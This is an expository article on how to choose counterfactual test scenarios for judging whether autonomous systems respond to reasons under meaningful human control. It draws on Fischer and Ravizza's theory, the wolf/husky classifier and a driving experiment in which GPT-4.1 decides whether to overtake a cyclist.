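# Choosing the situations for a reasons-responsiveness test of an autonomous system

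## What does it mean to test whether an autonomous system responds to reasons?

Meaningful human control is the kind of control over an autonomous system that makes it fair to hold people responsible for what the system does. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once a person has launched them. Article 36, a British campaigning organisation, argued that humans and not computers should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force, and many scholars and policy-makers took up the idea. They were worried about responsibility gaps, where a machine does harm and no person knew enough about its behaviour, or had enough control over it, to deserve the blame. Philosophers dispute whether such gaps occur. Some think that the familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover almost every case, while others answer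 that nobody can predict, even in principle, what a learning system will do. According to *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, an account of control is useful to both camps, since even the sceptics admit that it can be very hard to work out who is to blame when people work with complex machines.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes that people control an autonomous system only if the system, together with the people around it, would behave differently when there were good reasons to do so. Having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on is causally involved but has neither the information nor the options to guide the outcome. To test whether a system meets the requirement, someone has to choose situations that never arose and ask what the system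 would have done in them.

### Guidance control

The requirement comes from a theory about people. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked what kind of control a person needs over an action to be morally responsible for it. They are compatibilists, meaning they think a person can be responsible for an action even if it has a complete causal explanation. That makes their theory a natural one to extend to machines. If responsibility depended on an uncaused power that only humans have, handing any decision to a machine might end responsibility for it.

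According to Fischer and Ravizza, a person has guidance control over an action when the mechanism, the process that actually produced the action, responds to reasons and is the person's own. A person does not own the mechanism in cases of brainwashing or subliminal persuasion, where the behaviour may be sensible but responds to somebody else's reasons. A person who knowingly settles an important question by tossing a coin still owns the mechanism, because they chose to rely on a random process and have to accept the blame for the result.

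Responding to reasons requires both receptivity, the capacity to recognise a reason, and reactivity, the capacity to act on a recognised reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the difference with an agoraphobe who sees that somebody in the street needs help and could give it without serious risk. The agoraphobe accepts that this is a reason to go out but is prevented by the phobia, and so is receptive but not reactive. On an evening when nobody outside needs anything, an observer could not tell the agoraphobe from a neighbour who just prefers to stay at home. They differ in what they would do if there were a strong reason to go out, so the theory needs counterfactual scenarios, which are situations that did not occur (philosophers often call them "possible worlds"). Fischer and Ravizza do not require that the person could have brought such a scenario about. The scenarios serve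 only to reveal a disposition that the actual mechanism already has.

A test of reasons-responsiveness has to specify how many scenarios to use and which ones. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain Fischer and Ravizza's answer through a man who buys a concert ticket for $50. Suppose he would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy, which shows some receptivity, but would not have recognised $6 million as one. His grasp of prices now looks so strange that one correct response proves little, so Fischer and Ravizza require the scenarios in which a person recognises reasons to form an understandable pattern. For reactivity they require only one scenario in which the person acts on a sufficient reason, because they think that a mechanism able to react to one reason can react to any. They also distinguish strong, moderate and weak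 responsiveness. They say that how regular the recognition has to be is "a matter of judgment", so the theory left open which scenarios to include even before anyone applied it to a machine. Coates and Swenson (2012) extend the theory so that responsibility itself comes in degrees, depending on how well a person can recognise reasons and react to them, but any such degree is still relative to some set of scenarios.

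Todd and Tognazzini object to the theory with the case of Tony, who recognises that slapping people hurts them and that this is a reason not to do it, except that he cannot see one particular person's pain as a reason at all. Tony slaps that person. He seems to pass the theory's test because he recognises reasons regularly across nearly every scenario, yet it is hard to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise. One repair they consider is to require receptivity to the reason actually present, as well as the general pattern. A machine could likewise respond correctly in a long run of tests and still be unable to recognise a reason in the situation that matters.

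### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the theory to machines by expanding the mechanism from one person's deliberation to a human-machine system, which includes the machine, its operators, interfaces, rules of use and surroundings. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, gives the example of an automated vehicle, where the system includes the car, its driver, and the wider traffic environment with its legal and political arrangements. Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions then become two conditions on the human-machine system, called tracking and tracing.

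Tracing takes the place of ownership. The system's behaviour must be traceable to at least one designer or user who understands what the system can do (or is in a position to) and also understands that others may rightly blame them for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which this understanding is split between people, so nobody meets the condition. The programmers know a weapon's limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and the commanders accept that it is but overestimate the weapon. Some evidence suggests that ordinary people care about these conditions too. In one of the experiments in *In the loop, out of sync*, 520 people read about a hospital triage system whose mistake led to a patient's death. Whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions had a small effect on how much responsibility they assigned to the IT staff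 and the hospital board, and practically none on their view of the nurse who operated it.

The tracking condition takes the place of reasons-responsiveness. It requires that the system's behaviour vary with the relevant human moral reasons and with the facts that bear on them. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use a tennis match to illustrate the problem he was addressing. A viewer watching Federer close in on victory over Nadal in a Wimbledon final goes to make coffee. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows last year's final between the same two players instead. The viewer returns, sees Federer serving for the match, switches off the television and concludes that Federer is the champion. Play later resumes and Federer wins. The viewer's belief is true and well supported, but it is not knowledge, because the viewer would have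 believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

To exclude such cases Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridgement of a text from 1981, adds two conditions to true belief. Writing p for the proposition, B(p) for "the person believes p", ¬ for "not" and □→ for "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …", they are:

- ¬p □→ ¬B(p): if p were false, the person would not believe it.
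- p □→ B(p): if p were true, the person would believe it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven replace the believer with a machine. A soldier uses some method, perhaps a sensor with software, to find out whether children are present at a target. The method must satisfy two conditionals: if there were no children, it would not report any, and if there were children, it would report them. Both are needed because a sensor that never reports children satisfies only the first, and one that always reports them satisfies only the second.

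Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned to Nozick for the "would" in these sentences. In elementary logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. On a mission with no children near the target, "if children are present, the sensor reports them" is therefore true of both a working sensor and a broken one. The subjunctive version distinguishes the two because it concerns what the sensor would report if children were present. But nobody can tell from the mission record whether that version is true, so a tester has to construct the scenario or argue about what the sensor would report in it.

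Tracking requires a system to detect the relevant facts and to change its behaviour as those facts change the commander's reasons. If the figures at the target were young men carrying explosives, whom the commander might in principle regard as a legitimate target, the system should be able to adapt to the change of plan. A system whose sensor misses children fails the first requirement. A system that reports children and fires anyway fails the second, much as the agoraphobe does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for probabilistic machine learning and accept that somebody may have to set a reliability threshold for each purpose, but they don't give a figure.

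A tester has to examine the people together with the machine, as a footnote by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven shows. They imagine a cockpit gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than the tank holds. The gauge tracks the fuel level for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that hasn't been told.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

The example that brings the choice of scenarios into the open is a program that sorts photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's telling, the program learns to classify new pictures correctly, until it turns out that it relies on snow in the background: most of the wolves in its training pictures stood on snow and the huskies did not. They then state what the program would have to do in order to track the animals. Shown a wolf, it answers "wolf". If it were shown a husky "in a great variety of possible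 worlds", it would not answer "wolf". If it were shown a wolf in a similar variety of worlds, it would answer "wolf". A program that goes purely by snow gives these answers:

| Photograph | Program's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | Wolf | Yes |
| Husky without snow | Husky | Yes |
| Husky on snow | Wolf | No |
| Wolf without snow | Husky | No |

A tester who uses only the scenarios in the first two rows will find no fault. The program fails the condition on huskies in the third row and the condition on wolves in the fourth. The program and the standard of correctness are the same in all four rows. Only the range changes, which is the set of counterfactual scenarios in which the test requires the right response.

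The program was real, but its history differs a little from the philosophers' version. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier to find out whether people would notice. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that it sorted new pictures "unfailingly", but it got only eight of the ten pictures shown to the subjects right. It failed on the one wolf without snow and the one husky with it. That score depends heavily on the choice of pictures. A classifier that goes by snow would have scored ten if all the wolves and none of the huskies had snow behind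 them, and zero if it had been the other way round.

The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one course in machine learning. After seeing the ten pictures and the classifier's answers, 10 of them trusted it to work well in the real world, and only 12 mentioned the snowy background as something it might be using. Ribeiro and his colleagues then showed them which parts of each picture had driven the answer. After that, only 3 students trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow. The experiment was small, as Ribeiro and his colleagues acknowledge, but it suggests that having the right scenarios in the test is not always enough, because the students had seen both of the classifier's failures from the start. A tester who did not already suspect the snow would also have had no particular reason to include a picture of a husky standing in it.

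*LIMEtree* (2020), a later paper on the same explanation technique, casts some doubt on the role of snow in the husky picture. The technique covers up segments of an image and records how the prediction changes. But filling a snowy segment with its own average colour produces an off-white patch that still looks like snow, so the test may hardly have removed the snow. The criticism is based on a model that names dog breeds rather than the two-way classifier of 2016, and it doesn't affect the pattern across the 60 photographs. It does show that a tester can try to vary one feature of a scenario and fail.

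### The missing rule

Three phrases in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven bear on the choice of scenarios for applying the tracking condition. The wolf example refers to "a great variety of possible worlds", illustrated by snow and green vegetation. The design guideline near the end calls for responsiveness in "a sufficient number of occasions". The formal statement of the condition refers to the moral reasons "relevant in the circumstances". None of these is a rule for choosing scenarios. The first doesn't specify what should vary, which could be the background, the light, the age of the wolf, or whether the image is a drawing. A thousand photographs of wolves on snow could satisfy the second. The third selects reasons rather than scenarios, and the circumstances it refers to are presumably the actual ones, whereas the test is about hypothetical ones.

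Some of this openness is deliberate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that whose reasons a system should track has to be settled case by case, and that the required responsiveness varies with the setting, so a care robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. Kozlovski likewise finds it hard to say, outside a particular design context, which reasons are relevant, but insists that any system needs some way of narrowing them down. This is a fair defence of leaving open the reference answer, the response that the reasons in a given scenario call for, but not of leaving open the range of scenarios to test. The correct label for a husky was never in dispute, yet the verdict on the classifier still depended on which huskies the tester included.

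Nozick doesn't supply the missing rule either. He illustrates his conditionals with a reading on which only the possible worlds closest to the actual one count, though he commits himself to no particular theory of these worlds. On that reading, a picture of a husky on snow matters to the test if and only if it could easily have come up. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven keep Nozick's conditionals but ask for a great variety of worlds, and they don't replace the restriction to close ones with another rule.

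Their own discussion of cars suggests the opposite. They suggest that a vehicle that cannot safely deal with pedestrians and cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if the road authority gives automated vehicles separate lanes, where they never meet a pedestrian. But a great variety of possible worlds surely includes one in which a pedestrian climbs the barrier, and there the vehicle fails. One can reply that the lanes are part of the human-machine system, which responds to the danger by keeping people and vehicles apart. This reply holds only while the barrier keeps pedestrians out, so the tester must again choose whether the range of scenarios includes one in which it doesn't.

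There are four main candidates for that range. The first includes only situations close to the actual one, in the spirit of Nozick. The second includes all the conditions in which the designers meant the system to function, which engineers of automated vehicles call its operational design domain. The third adds reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use the maker did not intend but could expect from ordinary human behaviour. The fourth extends to conditions unlike the system's training data, such as a husky on snow, which was unlike every husky in those 20 training photographs.

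## What stays the same and what changes from one scenario to the next?

To build a counterfactual scenario, a tester keeps the mechanism that produced the actual behaviour and changes the facts that give reasons for or against that behaviour. Ribeiro (2011), in *Semicompatibilismo, responsabilidade e manipulação*, quotes Fischer as saying that "we hold fixed the kind of mechanism that actually issues in the choice" and the action, and then see whether the person responds suitably to reasons. To test whether a weapon's sensor tracks the presence of children, for example, the tester leaves the sensor, its software and its operator unchanged and places children at the target in the scenario.

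Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, discusses a case that helps explain why the mechanism has to stay fixed. Jones decides for himself to keep some money. If he had been about to do anything else, he would first have blushed, and the Devil, who was watching for the blush, would have made him keep the money anyway. Jones did not blush, and the Devil did nothing. Suppose a tester asks whether Jones would have given the money back if he had had a strong reason to. If the Devil stays in the scenario, Jones keeps the money whatever the reason, and so seems not to respond to reasons. On Fischer's approach, the tester leaves the Devil out, because he played no part in what Jones actually did, and asks what Jones's own deliberation would have led to.

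Fischer and Ravizza treat the world outside the agent in the same way. John sees a child struggling in the water, believes he could easily save it, and walks on because he can't be bothered. He doesn't know that a man nearby keeps sharks in a pen and would release them if and only if John jumped in. Fischer and Ravizza leave out the release of the sharks, since it would happen only in the alternative scenario, and conclude that John is responsible for not saving the child. The philosopher Carl Ginet disagrees because he thinks John had no more control over the child's fate than if the sharks had been swimming freely, a case in which all three agree that John is not responsible.

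This procedure needs care when the mechanism is a human-machine system. A safety driver is in the Devil's position, because the driver just watches the road on an uneventful trip and would grab the wheel only in an alternative scenario with an emergency. Yet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count operators as part of the system, so a tester who removed the driver would be testing a different system. The same goes for an automatic emergency brake that never fired. A backup that belongs to the system stays in the scenario even if it did nothing on the actual trip. The tester therefore needs a description of the system before constructing any scenarios.

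### What has to stay the same in a human-machine system

Software is the easiest part to hold fixed, because a tester can keep an exact copy. The copy has to include the program, settings and instructions as they were at the time of the event. If the maker has updated the program since an accident, a test of the new version only shows what the new version would do. A system that keeps learning in use is harder to hold fixed, since it may have changed between the accident and when someone copied it.

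Training is harder to hold constant because it consists of what people know. It can change what a crew does, as with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's cockpit gauge, which always reads 10% too high. Suppose a flight needs 1,000 kg of fuel and crews refuel whenever they believe the tank holds less. A crew that knows about the error corrects for it, while a new crew takes the reading at face value. With 1,050 kg in the tank, the gauge shows 1,155 kg, and both crews rightly take off. With 850 kg, it shows 935 kg, and both rightly refuel. With 950 kg, it shows 1,045 kg, so the crew that knows about the error refuels, while the new crew takes off without enough fuel. The two crews act differently only when the tank holds between about 909 kg and 1,000 kg.

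If a tester wants to find out what a new crew would have done, using an experienced crew therefore changes the mechanism, even if the gauge is the same. Telling the new crew about the gauge before the test begins also changes the mechanism.

Workload can change how people use what they know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report a warning from Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, that autonomous weapons are likely to add to the mental demands on already overburdened generals. Before using such a weapon, a general would have to consider, among other things, its range and accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, whether the staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with it. Someone who weighs all this correctly in a seminar might not do so in a battle. In a test meant to explain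 what happened in a battle, participants should be about as busy as they were then.

The interface matters for a similar reason. Collision avoidance systems make aircraft swerve out of each other's way. Pilots defer to these systems by default in split-second emergencies, but they can override them, and there are policies about when they should, such as when the other pilot has obviously overridden theirs. Whether a pilot would follow such a policy presumably depends on how soon the cockpit makes the other plane's behaviour obvious. In a simulator with a clearer display, a pilot might correctly override the system when they would not have done so in the real cockpit.

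Some tests can vary training and workload. A regulator who wants to know whether an aircraft is safe with all the crews that will fly it has good reason to vary both. But the regulator is then testing a broader mechanism than the one that operated on a particular flight.

### Broad and narrow descriptions

One objection to this freedom is that any event fits many descriptions of the mechanism behind it, and they can lead to different verdicts. Suppose the new crew takes off with 950 kg. If the mechanism is "a crew that does not know about the error", it fails the test. If it is "this airline's pilots reading this gauge", it passes in some scenarios and fails in others, depending on who is on duty. A narrower description, "a crew looking at a gauge that shows 1,045 kg", leaves hardly anything to test, because the reading can no longer change with the fuel. If the mechanism is "the airline's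 safety management", it may respond quite well, since somebody would eventually notice that aircraft kept landing with less fuel than expected. All four descriptions are true of the same flight, so a tester could determine the verdict by choosing a description before constructing any scenarios.

The same problem arises with people. Fischer discusses Alfred Mele's example of Fred, an agoraphobe who has not left his house in ten years but would leave it if there were a raging fire. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, Fred is responsible for staying in, because he would go out in the fire scenario with the relevant things held fixed. But it isn't obvious that they are held fixed. If the mechanism is Fred's way of deciding whether to go out, the fire leaves it in place. If the mechanism is a way of deciding that his phobia dominates, the fire may have replaced it with another, in which case we learn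 nothing from the scenario about how he decides on ordinary days. Fischer isn't sure what to say about Fred and is open to tightening the theory so that he no longer counts as responsible.

Ginet proposed avoiding the difficulty by dropping talk of mechanisms. A tester would instead ask whether the agent, with all the dispositions it actually had at the time, would have recognised and acted on a suitable pattern of reasons. Fischer is open to the idea but worries that the same difficulty will return. Applying Ginet's test requires separating the dispositions a person really had from those he would have had in other scenarios, which again requires some criterion for which features matter. Fischer admits that his own approach faces puzzles about how to tell mechanisms apart, and cites an earlier article suggesting that they are not fatal. This is a reasonable answer to Ginet, since a problem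 that both theories share is no reason to prefer Ginet's, but it doesn't help a tester choose a description.

Ginet's proposal is easier to carry out with software than with people, because a tester can save the program's actual state. But a complete record of the moment also includes the sensor readings, and the tester has to change some of those to create a new scenario. The tester can't determine from the record alone which parts belong to the mechanism and which to the circumstances.

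The purpose of the test is a better guide. The test is meant to establish whether particular people had control, so the description of the mechanism can start with those people. If the question is whether a captain who knew about the gauge had control of the flight, the mechanism should include the captain's knowledge. A test of the airline's control should leave that knowledge out, because the airline decides who flies and whether anyone tells new crews about the error. A change of crew is an ordinary event that the airline's procedures ought to handle. The tester still has some freedom in describing the mechanism, but can't clear the airline by testing only its best-informed crew. Writing the description down before seeing any results also helps.

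### An experiment with a cyclist

In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) turned the tracking condition into an experiment. They had a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and answers in text, make decisions for an automated vehicle. The scene comes from a video of a Tesla that followed a cyclist for a long time because it was not allowed to cross double solid yellow lines into the empty opposite lane. The model received a picture of a similar road from a driving simulator and a list of numbers describing the situation, for instance that a cyclist was riding at 13 km/h ten metres ahead and that the car had been following for 24 seconds. The model had to choose between overtaking and staying behind.

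In some runs, the instructions also listed 13 kinds of reason, including safety, rule compliance, efficiency, comfort and fairness. The model was to put avoiding physical harm first and weigh the rest against each other. The list came from *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), which was based on interviews with 18 specialists from universities and industry. The reference answer also came from these interviews, in which a clear majority of the experts recommended overtaking despite the lines.

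The first stage compared three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 under different instructions. Some instructions added a reasoning method. In "step by step", the model was told to reason in steps before deciding, and in "branching", it was told to work through the benefits and risks of each option. Each combination of version and instructions ran 30 times on the empty road. The table shows how often the model overtook.

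| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Role and reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Role, reasons, step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Role, reasons, branching | 30 | 25 | 11 |

None of the models ever overtook without the reasons, even when the instructions asked for step-by-step or branching reasoning. The largest model always overtook when it was given the reasons and asked for either kind of reasoning. Suryana and colleagues conclude that the model needs explicit reasons to reproduce the experts' recommendation in this scene.

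However, the road, the cyclist and the figures were the same in every cell of this table. The models and instructions changed, and these belong to the mechanism. The comparison could still count as a test of tracking, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a system to respond to people's reasons as well as to facts, and the reasons people gave the model differed between rows. But the list was either there in full or missing. Nobody gave the model a list that ranked the law above efficiency, to see whether it would go back to staying behind. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model responded to the content of the reasons or would respond the same way to any instructions that let it weigh the law against something else. The reasoning method, which is not a reason to overtake, accounted for the last ten of GPT-4.1's 30 decisions.

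The software version also has to stay fixed, because different versions can respond differently to the same reasons. In the table, GPT-4.1 overtook in two thirds of its runs when given the reasons alone, and GPT-4.1 nano in none. Suryana and colleagues left out newer models, such as GPT-5.2, because of cost and limited access, so their figures cover one model family that was no longer the latest when they wrote.

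They then took GPT-4.1 with the reasons and ran it in three scenes, 30 times in each condition. The first was the empty road again. In the second a car was approaching, 8.5 seconds from a collision at the point where the vehicle would be in the opposite lane. In the third a car was following behind and nothing was coming. The model could either explain its decision at any length or had to keep to a few sentences. Converted from percentages, the numbers of runs in which it overtook were:

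| Scene | Step by step, no limit | Step by step, short | Branching, no limit | Branching, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 15 | 29 | 23 | 29 |
| Car approaching | 9 | 0 | 28 | 0 |
| Car behind | 5 | 3 | 12 | 1 |

The paper describes the explanations in the first comparison as unlimited in its method section but as short in its results section. GPT-4.1 overtook in 30 of 30 runs in that comparison with both reasoning methods. On the same empty road in the later test, it overtook in 29 of 30 runs with short explanations, but in only 15 and 23 of 30 without a limit. The first comparison therefore almost certainly used short explanations, and its perfect score depends on them.

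Suryana and colleagues chose branching reasoning for the second stage, partly because it "remains strongly aligned with expert judgment" when a car is approaching. They mean that the model overtook in 28 of 30 runs. But the experts had judged a scene with an empty opposite lane. With unlimited explanations, the chosen configuration overtook slightly more often when a car was coming (28 runs) than when nothing was (23). The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the model treated the approaching car as a reason to stay behind. Overtaking may still have been acceptable, since research cited in the paper found that human drivers overtake cyclists with a mean of only about 3.3 seconds to a collision, but that doesn't show that the experts would have recommended it.

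### Varying the facts

In the second stage, Suryana and colleagues kept the mechanism mostly fixed and changed the facts, as the theory requires. They used GPT-4.1 with the reasons and branching instructions, always with an approaching car. They varied the time to collision (five values from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds), whether a car was behind, whether a passenger was in a hurry, how long the vehicle had followed the cyclist (12, 18 or 24 seconds) and the length of the explanation. This gave 5 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 120 conditions, and they ran each one 30 times, for a total of 3,600 runs.

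They summarised the results with a logistic regression. Writing p for the probability of overtaking, the fitted equation is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.953 + 3.015T + 1.330B − 0.872U − 0.049F − 4.184L

T is the time to collision and F the following time, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. B is 1 if there is a car behind, U is 1 if the passenger is in a hurry, and L is 1 if the explanation has to be short. The odds of overtaking are p / (1 − p). Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change when that variable goes from 0 to 1.

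Going from the shortest to the longest time to collision multiplied the model's odds of overtaking by 20.4. With the other variables at 0, this raised the predicted probability from 12.4% to 74.3%. A car behind multiplied the odds by 3.8. A passenger in a hurry lowered the odds (odds ratio 0.42), although Suryana and colleagues expected the opposite. Following time had no significant effect. Short explanations divided the odds by about 66 (odds ratio 0.015). With short explanations, the predicted probability of overtaking is only about 4% even at the longest time to collision.

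The largest effect therefore came from the length of the model's explanation, which gives no reason for or against overtaking. The cyclist, the approaching car and the law are the same however many sentences the model writes. On the empty road, short explanations had the opposite effect, raising the number of runs in which the model overtook from 23 to 29 with branching instructions and from 15 to 29 with step-by-step ones. General caution, like that of a person who has to decide in a hurry and sensibly takes the safer option, can't explain both results.

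How serious this is depends on how the mechanism is described. If the mechanism is GPT-4.1 with these instructions, at any answer length, then an irrelevant factor, the length, can override most of the relevant ones, and the system tracks reasons badly. If each length is a separate mechanism, the one with unlimited explanations responds strongly to the time to collision, and the one with short explanations hardly ever overtakes in front of an approaching car. The second description would be more convincing if a car could use the unlimited version, but its answers took 16 to 20 seconds on average in the three-scene test, against 4 to 6 seconds for short ones. Suryana and colleagues used short explanations to save time when they connected the model to a moving car in the simulator, so the car was not driven by the version that had produced most of the varied responses in the second stage. The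 car overtook on the empty road and stayed behind when another car was coming, which fits the short-explanation columns of the table.

The other effects also depend on the surrounding scenario. A car behind made overtaking more likely in the second stage, where another car was always approaching, but much less likely when nothing was approaching. With branching instructions and nothing approaching, a car behind reduced the number of runs with overtaking from 23 to 12 when explanations had no length limit, and from 29 to 1 when they were short. A single odds ratio of 3.8 would therefore misrepresent how the model responds to a car behind. Following time may have had no effect because of the values tested. Suryana and colleagues cite research that cyclists become uncomfortable at about 10 seconds, and the shortest time they tested was 12. All their scenarios included an uncomfortable cyclist,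 so they couldn't show what the model would do without one.

The scenarios also may not have changed as intended. The picture of the approaching car stayed the same throughout the second stage, while the text gave times to collision from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds. On a real road, a closer car would also look closer. The experiment shows that the model responds to a number in its instructions, but a vehicle that had to judge the distance from its cameras might do worse.

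### Every scenario needs its own answer

Explanation length makes no difference to what the car ought to do, so the 120 conditions contain 60 driving situations. Each needs a reference answer before anyone can judge whether the model was right. The experts' recommendation doesn't supply one, because a car is approaching in all 60 situations, while the scene that Suryana and colleagues described to the experts had an opposite lane that was "currently empty". That scene also included a passenger with an important meeting, who isn't among the first stage's listed variables, so even the empty road in the experiment didn't quite match what the experts judged.

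The second stage therefore measures sensitivity, meaning how much the decision changes when a fact changes, but not whether the decision is correct. A model that overtakes more often when it has more time seems to respond in the right direction, but it could still overtake far too early at every value. At the shortest time to collision, 1.7 seconds, staying behind is presumably right, so a model that overtook in 12.4% of runs there would be wrong about once in eight. The case of the hurried passenger is harder to judge. Suryana and colleagues treat urgency as a reason to overtake, and they see the model's tendency to stay behind as a lack of responsiveness to efficiency. A cautious driver might think that a passenger's hurry is a poor reason to cross a double line in front of another car. Without a reference answer, the same result can count as a failure to respond to a reason or as a correct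 decision to give it no weight.

A tester can sometimes find mistakes without knowing the right answer for every scenario. If it is right to overtake when the time to collision is 5.1 seconds, it should also be right at 6.8 seconds when everything else is the same. With longer following times, the rate of overtaking sometimes fell once the time to collision passed the middle of the range, which looks like a mistake. These comparisons can expose inconsistent behaviour with little effort, but they don't establish when the system should overtake rather than stay behind.

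The model's explanations can't replace reference answers either. Suryana and colleagues required the model to acknowledge that crossing the lines was illegal, and it did so in all 360 explanations from the three-scene test, whether or not it overtook. Mentioning a reason is at best a sign of receptivity. Only the model's decisions can show whether it reacts to the reason, and only if the reason is absent from some scenarios, but every scenario in the experiment had the double line.

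### Ways of generating scenarios

The experiment combined two ways of producing scenarios. Experts and earlier research on drivers suggested which facts might matter, and the team then crossed a few values of each. Experts are good at suggesting facts that give reasons, and they can supply the reference answer in the same conversation. But interviewing them is slow and expensive, and the interviews that produced the recommendation to overtake lasted about 45 to 60 minutes each. Experts can also raise only the factors that occur to them, and they may miss some, just as the students often overlooked the snow in the wolf and husky pictures.

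Testing every combination of values shows how factors work together, which asking about one factor at a time would not reveal. But each added factor multiplies the number of scenarios. Adding one more yes-or-no fact, such as rain, to the second stage would have doubled its runs to 7,200 and its reference answers from 60 to 120.

A tester can instead give each variable a range and let a program pick values from it. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis on autonomous systems, proposes a way to analyze whether a system behaved intentionally, which could help determine responsibility after it has caused unintended harm. The analysis combines a record of what the system did with evidence from counterfactual scenarios, for which the thesis specifies ranges. Picking from a range can produce values that a grid would skip, but random picks may still miss a small region where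 the system fails. If a program picked fuel levels at random between 0 and 2,000 kg, with every level equally likely, fewer than one in twenty would fall in the band where the new crew makes its mistake.

Automatic search looks for such regions deliberately, by changing a scenario step by step and following the changes that bring the system closer to a different decision. To find the fuel level at which the new crew stops refuelling, a program could repeatedly halve the range of possible levels. After 11 trials it would locate the point, at about 909 kg, to within a kilogram. The crew should go on refuelling up to 1,000 kg, so this is a fault, and the program can detect it because a simple calculation gives the correct decision. No such calculation exists for the cyclist. A search could find the time to collision at which the model begins to overtake, but somebody would still have to decide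 whether that was too soon.

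## How close to the actual case must the scenarios be?

A tester has to look at different scenarios for each of Fischer and Ravizza's three grades of reasons-responsiveness. *The Requirement of Alternative Possibilities for Moral Responsibility* (Whiteley, 1992) discusses the two earlier grades. A mechanism is strongly responsive if, given a sufficient reason to do otherwise, the person would recognise it and act on it. It is weakly responsive if there is some possible reason for which the person would do otherwise. Moderate responsiveness, the standard Fischer and Ravizza finally adopted, lies in between.

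One of Fischer's examples is a basketball fan who has to finish a manuscript by the next day. The deadline is sufficient reason to stay at home, but he goes to the game anyway, so his decision-making is not strongly responsive. It is weakly responsive, because he would have stayed at home if the ticket had cost $1,000. The fan is surely responsible for going, which suggests that strong responsiveness is too strict a standard for responsibility. According to Whiteley, weak responsiveness is too lenient unless there are limits on which possible reasons count.

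The grades differ in how far from the actual situation a tester has to look. The strong grade concerns what the system would do if it had a sufficient reason to do otherwise. On the standard analysis, which owes most to the philosopher David Lewis, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in the closest possible world in which A is true, meaning the one most similar to ours. The strong grade therefore depends on the most similar scenario that contains a sufficient reason to do otherwise. The fan fails because the actual situation already contained such a reason, and nothing is more similar to the actual situation than itself. The weak grade requires only one success, in any scenario, however remote. A tester will still want to keep the laws of physics fixed, since a car's behaviour under different laws of friction is no evidence about its brakes. The moderate grade requires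 the system to recognise reasons in an understandable pattern across many scenarios, but to react to them in at least one.

### Four cars that did not brake

Suppose a car drives itself at 40 km/h along a residential street on a dry afternoon. A woman in a dark coat is standing on the kerb 30 metres ahead. The car doesn't slow down, and she stays on the kerb as it passes. Would the car have braked if there had been sufficient reason to?

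The most similar scenario with such a reason is presumably the one in which the woman steps into the road. In others, a child runs out, a cyclist falls over, or a lorry lies across both lanes. The table describes four imaginary cars that would all have driven past the woman on the kerb in exactly the same way.

| Car | Detects | Brakes for | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Only the woman | The woman | Passes | Fails | Passes |
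| B | Everything except the woman | Everything it detects | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| C | Everything | Only the lorry | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| D | Only the lorry | The lorry | Fails | Fails | Passes |

All four cars pass the weak test, so it can't tell them apart. Only car A passes the strong test, although it would run over the child. Whiteley takes strong responsiveness to mean that a person always responds to sufficient reasons, and car A would fail on that reading too. But what would happen in the closest scenario doesn't support "always". If a tester wants a wide range of correct responses, the definition has to require them.

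Car B passes the moderate test because it detects obstacles in a regular pattern and brakes for them. It has a gap like that of Tony, who recognised everyone's pain as a reason except one person's. Car C passes because the moderate test requires only one reaction, and it brakes for the lorry.

Cyr and Tognazzini (2024) explain in *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility* that Fischer and Ravizza would excuse somebody with a blind spot for certain reasons. A tester therefore has to check whether the system recognises many different reasons. Fischer and Ravizza are more lenient about reactions because they think the capacity to act on recognised reasons is "all of a piece", without such gaps.

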